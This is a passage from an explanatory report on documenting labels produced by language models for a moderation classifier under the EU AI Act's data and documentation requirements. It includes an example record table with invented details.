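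The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out what developers of high-risk systems must do with training, validation and test data. They must manage labelling and data cleaning appropriately and state what they assume the data measure. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", as free of errors as possible, and suited to the people and setting for which the system is intended.

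Article 10 doesn't ban model-written labels or set a maximum error rate, but a developer who had measured only how well the classifier agreed with the labelling model would struggle to show that the labels were as free of errors as possible. The requirement to state assumptions also matters for labels such as "professional tone", which may partly measure dialect.

The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

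### What to publish with the labels

The table shows a record that the forum could publish with its labels or classifier, filled in with invented details.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Labelling model | Qwen3.8-27B, exact file version, temperature 0, run on the forum's own computers |
| Date | 3–5 November 2026 |
| Prompt | Full text, including question order, examples and answer format; four versions tried |
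| Category scheme | Version 2; a post counts as abusive if most members of any listed group would find it so |
| Texts | 10,000 random posts from 2026; ethics approval number; texts not released |
| Share of human labels | 2% of training labels (200 corrections); all test labels |
| Annotators | Two per post, paid hourly, unable to see the model's labels, told not to use AI |
| Validation by group | False positive rate 26% ± 4 for African American English and 6% ± 2 for other posts, from 400 harmless posts each; recall reported in the same way |
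| Classifier | BERT, cut-off 0.5, five training runs, with the range of results for each group |
| Licence and terms | Model under Apache 2.0; labels free to reuse; dated copies of all terms kept |
| Known problems | Often flags posts that quote abuse; do not use to remove posts automatically |

Published guidance covers parts of this record. Fang and colleagues recommend recording the model version and prompt. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) suggests also recording the layout of the task. In that study, seven models labeled 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. The designs differed in, among other things, whether one request covered both offensive language and hate speech, and whether the model also had to state its confidence.

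For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex 4* page requires documentation of where the data came from and how they were selected, cleaned and labelled. *TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the AI Act's documentation. A team can also use datasheets for datasets, which record how data were collected and labelled, and model cards, which report results by group. Both formats were designed before labelling with language models became common, so the team would need to add the prompt, the share of human labels and the provider's terms.

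Publishing the prompt can expose someone if its examples are real posts or medical notes. The team should use invented examples from the start, since replacing real ones later would mean publishing a different prompt from the one that produced the labels.
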